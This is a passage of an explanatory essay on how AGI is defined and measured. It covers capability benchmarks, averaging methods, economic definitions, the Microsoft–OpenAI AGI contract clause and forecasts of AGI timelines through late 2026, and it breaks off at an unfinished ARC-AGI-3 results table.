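Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every domain, not merely someone with a degree, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean 57% of a typical graduate's score. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and algebra at the level of a school mathematics competition. Few graduates could answer all of these. Hendrycks and colleagues give no score for a sample of real people, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 was behind a typical graduate in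 total or ahead, although an ordinary adult would certainly have beaten it at remembering what happened the day before.

### How to combine the scores

Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90, which looks close to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0. Its minimum is also 0. The table shows the effect of raising the tenth score while the other nine stay at 100.

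| Tenth score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 1 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 50 |

A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90, so its total failure in one domain barely affects the result. The geometric mean is so sensitive to that failure that a single point in the tenth domain would raise it from 0 to about 63. The minimum depends only on the weakest domain, so the system ties with one that scores 0 in every domain.

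Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues against the arithmetic mean. Human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory, and in a complex machine the weakest part often limits the whole. Fourati uses a family of averages that includes the arithmetic and geometric means:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati averages M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

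Some of these results depend on how the calculation handles zeros. GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16 because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down. The reported 16 fits a replacement value of one millionth of full marks, and a value a thousand times smaller would cut it to about 8. With the one-millionth value, the system with nine perfect scores would get 25 instead of 0.

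Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's original puzzles. This is weak support. Benchmark designers can lower everybody's percentage by adding harder questions, so there is no reason the two figures should match.

A bigger problem with turning one zero into a total of zero is that it gives the wrong answer for some people. Someone deaf from birth would score 0 for auditory processing, and so 0 overall by the geometric mean or the minimum, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. People find other ways to do things, and a machine might too.

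But some weaknesses are much harder to work around than deafness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% in total but can't store memories, and so could do far less than its total suggests. They chose the arithmetic mean for convenience, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside it. That recommendation seems right, because whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the job, which no averaging formula takes into account.

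### A profile instead of a number

In the Google DeepMind framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and give no overall score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic eight. Hendrycks treats speed as a full domain, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware.

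To test a system, researchers would first give it many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and ranging from easy to very hard for people. They would keep the tasks private so that no developer could train on them, and an independent group would check the tasks and the results. They would then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

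This comparison is much better than one with an imagined well-educated adult, but it is still mostly a plan. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that there are few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

They describe two standards that a system might meet. The first is to beat the median person in all ten faculties, and the second is to reach the 99th percentile in all ten. The first is much stricter than matching a typical person. By definition, half of people are above the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, (½)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, would be above the median in all of them.

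Human abilities are correlated, which makes people who are above the median in all ten faculties much more common than they would be if abilities were independent. Suppose a person's score in each faculty is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for all ten, and a separate part. If all these parts are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median in every faculty if all ten separate parts are greater than minus the shared part. Minus the shared part follows the same bell curve as the separate parts, so each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, and about 1 person in 11 is above the median in every faculty.

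A realistic figure is probably near that. In people, the g factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in test scores. If ten faculties were equally correlated, this would imply correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56 between them, and between 1 person in 23 and 1 in 9 would be above the median in all ten. The figure would reach 1 in 2 only if the faculties were perfectly correlated.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties matches the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people in that half differ from one faculty to the next. A system only just above every median would outperform between 1 in 23 and 1 in 9 people in all ten, so most people would still beat it in at least one.

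### Minimal AGI, full AGI and a test from 1911

Legg now uses two thresholds for AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines a minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. A full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony.

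Minimal AGI requires less skill than the Competent level that Legg helped to define in 2023, because it involves ordinary people and ordinary tasks, but it allows fewer gaps. Legg would want the system to pass tests of all the typical tasks, and then for teams with full access to every detail of the system to spend months searching for a weak point without finding one.

A search like this has advantages over a fixed benchmark, because developers can't train on questions that nobody has written yet and the teams can follow up any hint of weakness. But few people would pass it either. Given months to study one healthy adult, a determined team would surely find something most people can do that this person can't, such as following a map or remembering faces. The teams would need a rule about which failures count, and a search that found nothing might only show that they hadn't looked hard enough.

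Others have proposed a few difficult tasks as tests. Gary Marcus suggested five: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues think failing some of these may show that a system is not an AGI, but they find it unclear whether passing them all would show that it is one.

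Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test, which may be the hardest of its kind, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen because a system limited to what was known in 1911 would have most of the ideas behind general relativity but not the theory itself. By then Einstein had published special relativity and had noticed that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone in a closed box. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. If the system succeeded, nobody could explain its success by saying it had read the theory in a textbook.

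The test would be difficult to run fairly. The world had produced far less text by 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, and a single footnote added after 1911 to a digitised old book could reveal the answer. The tester could also reveal the main idea by asking whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time.

The test also measures only the peak of human ability. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, so failing it would not be evidence against minimal AGI. A system that passed would be astonishing, but it might still be very bad at understanding a joke or planning a family holiday. The test covers only one part of the full range of abilities that Hassabis's definition requires.

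### Jagged profiles

A person who could rediscover general relativity could normally also plan a holiday, but a machine might be able to do only the first. AI systems have often had abilities nearly as uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls a model jagged if it performs at expert level on many challenging tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) traces the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and emphasises that a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks almost the same.

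For example, in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, to build a web page for practising three chess positions in which White can give checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces. But they could not reliably complete the task, most often because the positions were illegal. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable but would have made sure that the puzzles worked. The models could have checked the positions with chess software their code had already loaded.

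Mineault and colleagues say that newer models may well have fixed this fault. They explain the general pattern by arguing that models learn from the results of human thinking, mostly text, and that much of the thinking leaves little trace there. People seldom write down that they noticed an approach wasn't working and tried something else. The benchmarks that companies use to steer development also tend to leave out such abilities, so the gaps can go unnoticed. This explanation is plausible, but the best test of it would be the remedy they propose, which is to train models on data about human thought processes and brain activity.

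Calling an AI's abilities "jagged" treats the human profile as the smooth one, although human abilities would look very uneven measured against a computer's.

For a user, jaggedness makes an average score misleading. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pillars, with sections that alternate between 2 and 8 metres long. Longer sections are less safe. The average section is 5 metres long, but the long sections make up 80% of the bridge, so the average a person experiences while walking across is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pillars would halve every section, but the longer ones would still make up 80% of the bridge. Similarly, a better model can make fewer errors overall and remain just as uneven.

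Jaggedness also affects what a machine will be like when it first meets a human standard. Suppose a test requires a system to beat the median person in each of ten faculties. A system above the 95th percentile in nine of them but at the 20th in memory fails. Its developers then raise its memory to the 51st percentile, and it passes. Unless its other abilities got worse in the process, the first machine to count as "human-level" is far better than most people in nine of the ten faculties. Its weakest ability determines when it passes, and the others may have been superhuman for years. Legg's minimal AGI would likewise be minimal only in its weakest areas.

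The later the last weakness disappears, the further ahead it would be. The effect is smaller under a rule that requires only "most" tasks, because a system can pass while still having its worst weaknesses. Hendrycks's total would not show the effect at all, because no domain can earn more than ten points. GPT-5 already has a perfect score in mathematics, so a later model could not score higher there, however much better at mathematics it became.

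### What a human test measures in a machine

All these frameworks draw on tests designed for people, which may not measure the same thing in a machine. If a psychologist reads out a list of nonsense words and asks someone to repeat them in alphabetical order, the result is informative because people can hold only a few items in mind at once. A language model has the whole list in its input and can refer back to it for every word of its answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but this is little evidence that they have the ability the test reveals in people. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its name suggests.

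Morris and colleagues raised the objection in 2023, warning that many psychological tests might not be valid for computers and that researchers should check this before using them. Psychologists arrived at the ten domains by studying which abilities go together in people, and a neural network's abilities may not fall into the same groups.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by defining each ability by a type of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so a high score on any one dataset is usually necessary but never sufficient. Testers who suspect that a company has trained on the questions should reword them or write new ones. They also warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. A model that can't form lasting memories may reread a huge record of past conversations each time, which looks like memory but takes a lot of computation and stops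 working when a task lasts weeks. A model with unreliable recall may search the internet instead.

Rewording the questions is a good defence against memorised answers, but it doesn't help with the nonsense words, since a model could repeat any new list just as easily. The warning about contortions addresses the problem more directly, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition based on what systems can do. If rereading the record worked as well as memory for every task, it would be hard to say what the machine lacked.

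Burnell and colleagues care about what a system accomplishes, not how, so they don't object to a machine that remembers in an unhuman way. They worry that a task may fail to isolate the faculty it is supposed to test. If a system can look up the answers to a history quiz, for example, the quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They would use several kinds of task for each faculty and give the human sample any tools the machine has.

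This approach is reasonable, and it turns the objection into a question researchers can investigate. If a machine's low score for planning predicts trouble with long projects, as it presumably does in people, then the test measures something useful regardless of how the machine works internally. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish such links for their ten faculties. They also recommend testing a system on the particular job it will be used for, even if its profile is good.

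## Definitions by paid work, and how the definition moves the forecast

Employers usually judge job applicants by whether they can do the work, not by whether they can prove they have ten separate mental faculties. Some definitions of AGI apply the same standard to machines, which avoids having to settle what counts as memory or reasoning in a neural network. The tasks are also easier to list, because governments keep detailed records of what people do for a living and what they earn.

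The best-known definition of this kind comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has three conditions, all looser than they look.

### Autonomy, performance and value

"Highly autonomous" concerns how much help the system needs. A translation program is highly autonomous if it accepts a commission, asks the client about an ambiguous clause and delivers the finished text, but not if it writes a draft for a translator to correct. The charter sets no limit on the amount of help, and OpenAI's founders did not always use the phrase. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead when explaining a new legal structure meant to raise more capital. That is a lower requirement, since an automated machine can still need someone to set it up for every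 job. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, sets a much higher requirement, that the system be able to carry out complex projects lasting months.

The charter's phrase "outperform humans" does not specify in what respect. A system might give better legal advice than any solicitor but cost $10,000 a page to run, so it would outperform people on quality but nobody would hire it. The charter doesn't mention price. It also doesn't specify whether the system has to beat the average worker or the best one, and in most trades the difference between them is large.

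"Most economically valuable work" depends on how one measures work. Suppose desk jobs take up 40% of a country's working hours but earn 60% of its wages. A machine that was better than people at every desk job and nothing else would outperform them at most work measured by wages, but at only 40% of work measured by hours. "Economically valuable" presumably means work that someone pays for, so looking after a child counts when a nursery does it and perhaps not when a parent does.

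A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers used a definition that removed much of this vagueness. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machines had to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do that task in 2019. The relevant tasks were those in O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up current occupations, and respondents were to ignore any that law or custom reserves for people. Someone could test whether machines meet this definition, though it would take a great deal of money and time.

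But the survey's wording requires only that machines can do these things "collectively". A hundred thousand narrow programs, each built for one task, would satisfy it, though none of them would be general in any sense discussed so far. The charter has the same weakness because it uses the plural "systems". OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft used the singular, "a highly autonomous system", which rules out such a collection.

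### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

That contract made the definition worth a great deal of money. In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (Techyes, 2026) quotes the contract's definition, which matches the charter's almost word for word.

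For years OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that this caused tension, because Microsoft feared a premature declaration. The fear seems reasonable, since OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights by announcing that a vague condition had been met.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a profit threshold to the definition of AGI. AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, or about $100 billion. OpenAI capped its shareholders' returns at the time, so the threshold postponed AGI until the technology could pay the early investors everything they were due. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 that set a similar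 target for Microsoft, a $92 billion return on the roughly $13 billion it had invested by then, or about seven times its money.

A profit threshold is a poor definition of AGI because profit depends on competitors as well as on the product. If three companies built equally capable systems and undercut one another, none of them might ever earn $100 billion, while a company with a narrow program for designing drugs might earn it without competition. OpenAI was losing money when the threshold became public, and The Decoder reported that it did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The reported wording makes the profits necessary for AGI but does not say they would be sufficient. The threshold was still quite a sensible way to protect investors from an early announcement of AGI.

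The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025. From then on, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The statement from OpenAI (2025) lists what depended on the verdict:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service in selling access to the models, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
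- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless of the verdict, and would now include models developed after AGI.

The panel was an improvement because a party that profits from a verdict should not deliver it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* extends this point to definitions, arguing that a criterion written by an interested party is suspect, though not necessarily false, like a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The October statement did not give the standard that the experts would apply. A joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, said only that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

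Two months later the companies removed the trigger. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage, up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI published the same terms. Neither announcement mentions AGI, so the trigger's removal is an inference from the new dates, though a strong one. The announcements also don't cover Microsoft's access to research methods, which the panel could have ended early.

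OpenAI wanted to sell on other clouds, and both companies had reasons to prefer predictable payments, so the difficulty of defining AGI was not necessarily why they gave up on a definition. Still, they had tried using OpenAI's own judgement, a sum of money and a panel of experts before they settled on fixed dates.

### Growth, and the worker nobody meets

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested defining AGI by growth of 10% a year in the world economy, a test that no single company could declare it had passed. METR lists this among the economic definitions. At 10% growth, the economy doubles in a little over seven years, compared with twenty-eight years at 2.5%.

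Growth is an attractive test because it captures what many people expect AGI to do, without requiring agreement on a list of tasks or a mark for each. Statisticians already measure it, imperfectly, and a company can't train its model on the answers. But growth has many causes. China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year for three decades, mainly by investing heavily and moving people from farms to factories. Faster growth worldwide would be harder to attribute to other causes, though it could still come from something unrelated to general intelligence, such as very cheap energy.

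The reverse error, in which AGI arrives but growth stays well below 10%, seems more likely. Suppose that every product needs equal amounts of desk work and physical work, and that AI makes all the desk work instant and free. If all the desk workers moved to physical work, output would at most double. Spread over twenty years, that adds about 3.5% a year. Faster research and better robots might add much more, and OpenAI expects AI to enable double-digit growth. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress. By Nadella's test, then, even rapid progress would probably not count as AGI by 2050.

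A more direct approach is to ask whether a machine could replace a remote worker. Remote workers receive instructions by message, work on a computer and send back results, so an employer could in principle give a machine the same account and assignments. METR's definition is close to this, since it covers the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise uses AGI as shorthand for systems that can automate most cognitive labour.

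This test has an advantage over a list of tasks, because a job is more than the tasks in its description. A remote bookkeeper has to remember what the client said in March, notice that an invoice looks odd, and know when to stop and ask. A machine could do each listed task well in a separate trial and still fail at the job. But a firm might also reorganise its bookkeeping so that a machine that can't remember past conversations could do it. The job would then be gone, even though the machine couldn't do everything the bookkeeper did.

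### Moving targets

Definitions based on work easily confuse what a machine can do with what people use it for. OpenAI calls the gap between the two a "capability overhang" and notes that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. So far the gap is wide. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the share of work tasks done with AI assistance at 5.7% at the end of 2025, and finds no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026.

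If a definition requires actual use, a law against machine accountants could postpone AGI indefinitely, because meeting the definition would depend on regulation as well as on what machines can do. If it requires only ability, somebody has to test the machine at thousands of jobs, including many that employers would not hand over for an experiment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore leaves the economic definitions undecided until there is evidence of machines replacing labour. That evidence will tend to arrive late, after firms have reorganised, so people who rely on it may recognise AGI years after the machine could first do the work.

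Paid work also changes, because once a machine does a task cheaply, people stop earning much from it and move on to something else. A "computer" was once a person who did sums for a living, a skill no one now pays for. Suppose machines take over 60 of an economy's 100 kinds of paid work, and over the next decade people find 60 new kinds that machines can't yet do. The share of people's paid work that machines can do would then have fallen from 60% to 0%, although the machines got no worse. By this measure, AGI might stay out of reach for as long as people could find paid work that machines can't do.

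Fixing the list to one year solves that problem, which is presumably why the 2019 survey compared machines with the workers of that year. But a fixed list becomes outdated as work changes. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and modern farm machinery, increasingly without a driver, outperforms them at most of what they did. Judged against a list from 1800, that machinery would be well on the way to AGI. A list from 2025 will eventually have the same fault, though not for a while.

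Whether a definition includes physical work makes a large difference to any forecast date. The charter uses the word "work" without qualification, which would include nursing, plumbing and laying bricks. Fortune's summary of OpenAI's public definition covers only "cognitive tasks" and requires a system only to do them as well as a person, so it is easier to satisfy in two ways. A company could meet that standard years before anyone builds a robot that can do plumbing. Surgeons are hard to classify because their work needs both judgement and manual skill.

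### Forecasts of different things

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and much of that range comes from differences in how forecasters define AGI.

The most carefully specified forecast comes from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers they gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI in this forecast, a system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

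Some of these conditions are stricter than they first appear. The word "every" means that a system falling short in even one occupation would not count as AGI. A system that beat the best lawyers, programmers and physicists but only reached the 85th percentile of diplomats would fail. So would a system that its developer kept for internal use. But the cost limit is generous, since few employers would pay five times a person's wages for slightly better work.

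The panel forecast whether more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists before 2100, and if so, when. This is not quite the same as forecasting when such a system will exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they would agree. If they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the assumption that AGI happens at all, which changes the meaning of the date. An 80% chance that it happens at all, times a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people, but it shows that the typical expert did not think AGI more likely than not by 2050. A footnote to the results adds to the confusion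 by describing the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a good deal higher than the 90th percentile.

Shane Legg's forecast is much earlier, but it is for a much less capable system. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than half, provisionally 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI needs only the cognitive abilities of most people, who are not in the top tenth of any profession, let alone all of them. Demis Hassabis, who requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, expected AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, includes the forecast "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

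| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | a commercial system better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within the cost limit | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same panel, superforecasters | the same | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Legg | an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
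| Hassabis | a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| *State of AI Report 2026* | not stated | 2027 |

Nobody will be able to score the last forecast, because at the end of 2027 its supporters and critics can each choose a definition that makes them right.

### Every task or every occupation

An older survey shows how much wording alone can change a forecast date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One version of the question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other concerned "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.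 Both versions told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. This 69-year gap is very odd, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The second date should be about the same as the first, or earlier. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

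Grace and colleagues do not know why, but offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents were asked to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem more remote. Some people may have pictured only physical work when they read "occupations", or answered about adoption despite being told not to.

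The later date has some merit, since people who imagine a surgeon at work may notice difficulties they would miss when asked about "every task". But concrete examples can mislead too. Respondents most often named "computer and mathematical" occupations, which include their own, as among the last to be automated.

The form of the question mattered even when the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents gave a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% mark was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations and reports a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is less misleading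 than a single year, but averaging contradictory answers doesn't explain why they differ.

### Disagreement about the world

Forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. Legg's 65% and the panel's 2050, for example, are compatible. Someone could expect a machine with an ordinary person's abilities in 2027 and still think it would take another two decades to beat the top tenth of every profession at a tolerable price. They would have to believe that progress will slow a lot after the first milestone, which is an empirical assumption but not an absurd one.

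The gap between Hassabis and the panel is harder to explain by differences in definition. A system with every human cognitive ability, including the ability to do what Einstein did, should be able to do the work of a very good accountant. It might be too expensive, or its owner might not release it, but those obstacles are unlikely to take twenty years to remove. Hassabis's standard is in most respects at least about as hard to meet as the panel's, yet his date is far earlier, so they must disagree about how fast AI will improve. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because the panel answered in the spring and Hassabis spoke in the autumn, after several months of remarkable results.

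One of those results is an unusually clean test of the forecasts, because everyone knew what would count as success. Grace and colleagues had asked researchers when AI would solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which an American institute offers a million dollars. The answer in 2023 was 27 years. A similar survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, which Todd cites, gave a median of about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. The researchers misjudged how soon AI would do this, and unclear definitions don't explain their error.

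Todd compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the general public did so the most, and experts less so. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their six-month predictions held up well if read as six to eighteen months. Todd's own forecasts were among the more ambitious, but two of his five formal ones were still far too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September.

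The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon followed the same pattern. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the spring survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. But METR's definition of AGI includes projects that take two months of full-time work, which is about 320 hours, or roughly a hundred times as long.

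This record is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. Eighteen months is a short period, and the misses are not independent. Todd attributes many of his own misses to the single mistake of doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. The company leaders who did best also have a financial interest in optimism, and would have looked badly wrong if progress had slowed.

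The forecasters underestimated what the models would be able to do, but were much more accurate about how slowly the rest of the economy would change. Most of them correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So Todd's results should shorten a forecast of AGI defined by ability more than one defined by economic growth.

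## Whether AGI had arrived by late 2026

In September 2026 two leaders of the AI industry said that AGI had arrived, both in connection with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the system on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived". His post, which appears in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, also mentions the roughly 100,000 Nvidia processors that OpenAI used to train Astra and another 400,000 on the way.

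The AGI Society pointed out a week later that neither of them had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman came closest in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but AGI had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing". He thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. That is a forecast about people's opinions, and it could come true without any agreement on what a model has to do to count as AGI.

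Huang had accepted a definition once before. In March, according to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that AGI by this standard was already here, then hedged by saying that the success need not last. On a later earnings call, TechSpot reports, he called the milestone senseless because AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, though an AGI for certain tasks sounds a lot like narrow AI.

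OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with one another. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still won't call so strong a model an AGI, collects three answers they gave within ten days, including Brockman's. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put OpenAI 80% of the way there. TNW (2026) notes that OpenAI's official account did not use the term. When a reporter asked Brockman whether his statement was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft contract. The same statement might have gone to a panel of experts in March, but by September it had no contractual effect.

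### A game without instructions

The most striking evidence for the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles that Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation released in March. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes puzzles played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, where the player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The instructions tell a model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to send its moves.

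Like Chollet's original puzzles, the games rely only on basic ideas that people seem to grasp very early, which here include symmetry and gravity. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, so knowledge gained from reading is little help. In one, the player finds a way through a maze with guards and moving patrols. An easy opening level lets the player discover the basic idea, and later levels combine it with others. The foundation published 25 games as samples and kept 110 harder ones private, whose rules mostly differ from those of the samples.

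A model scores points for each level it completes, according to how many moves it needs:

level score = (moves a person needs ÷ moves the model needs)²

Only moves count, so a model may think for as long as it likes between them. The score for each level is the ratio of human moves to model moves, squared. If a person needs 10 moves, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Blind trial and error therefore scores almost nothing. Later levels carry more weight, and the final score is the average over all the games.

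The foundation says that people can solve every game, which is true collectively but not of each person. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it could go into the benchmark if at least two of them finished it. The formula also compares models with a fairly good player, the median among those who completed the level. A model that scores 100% has therefore done better than a typical member of the public would. In March the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

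### The model or the whole system

Six months later Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the private games the foundation uses for commercial models, depending on the software around it. Under the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at every level of reasoning effort.

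| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
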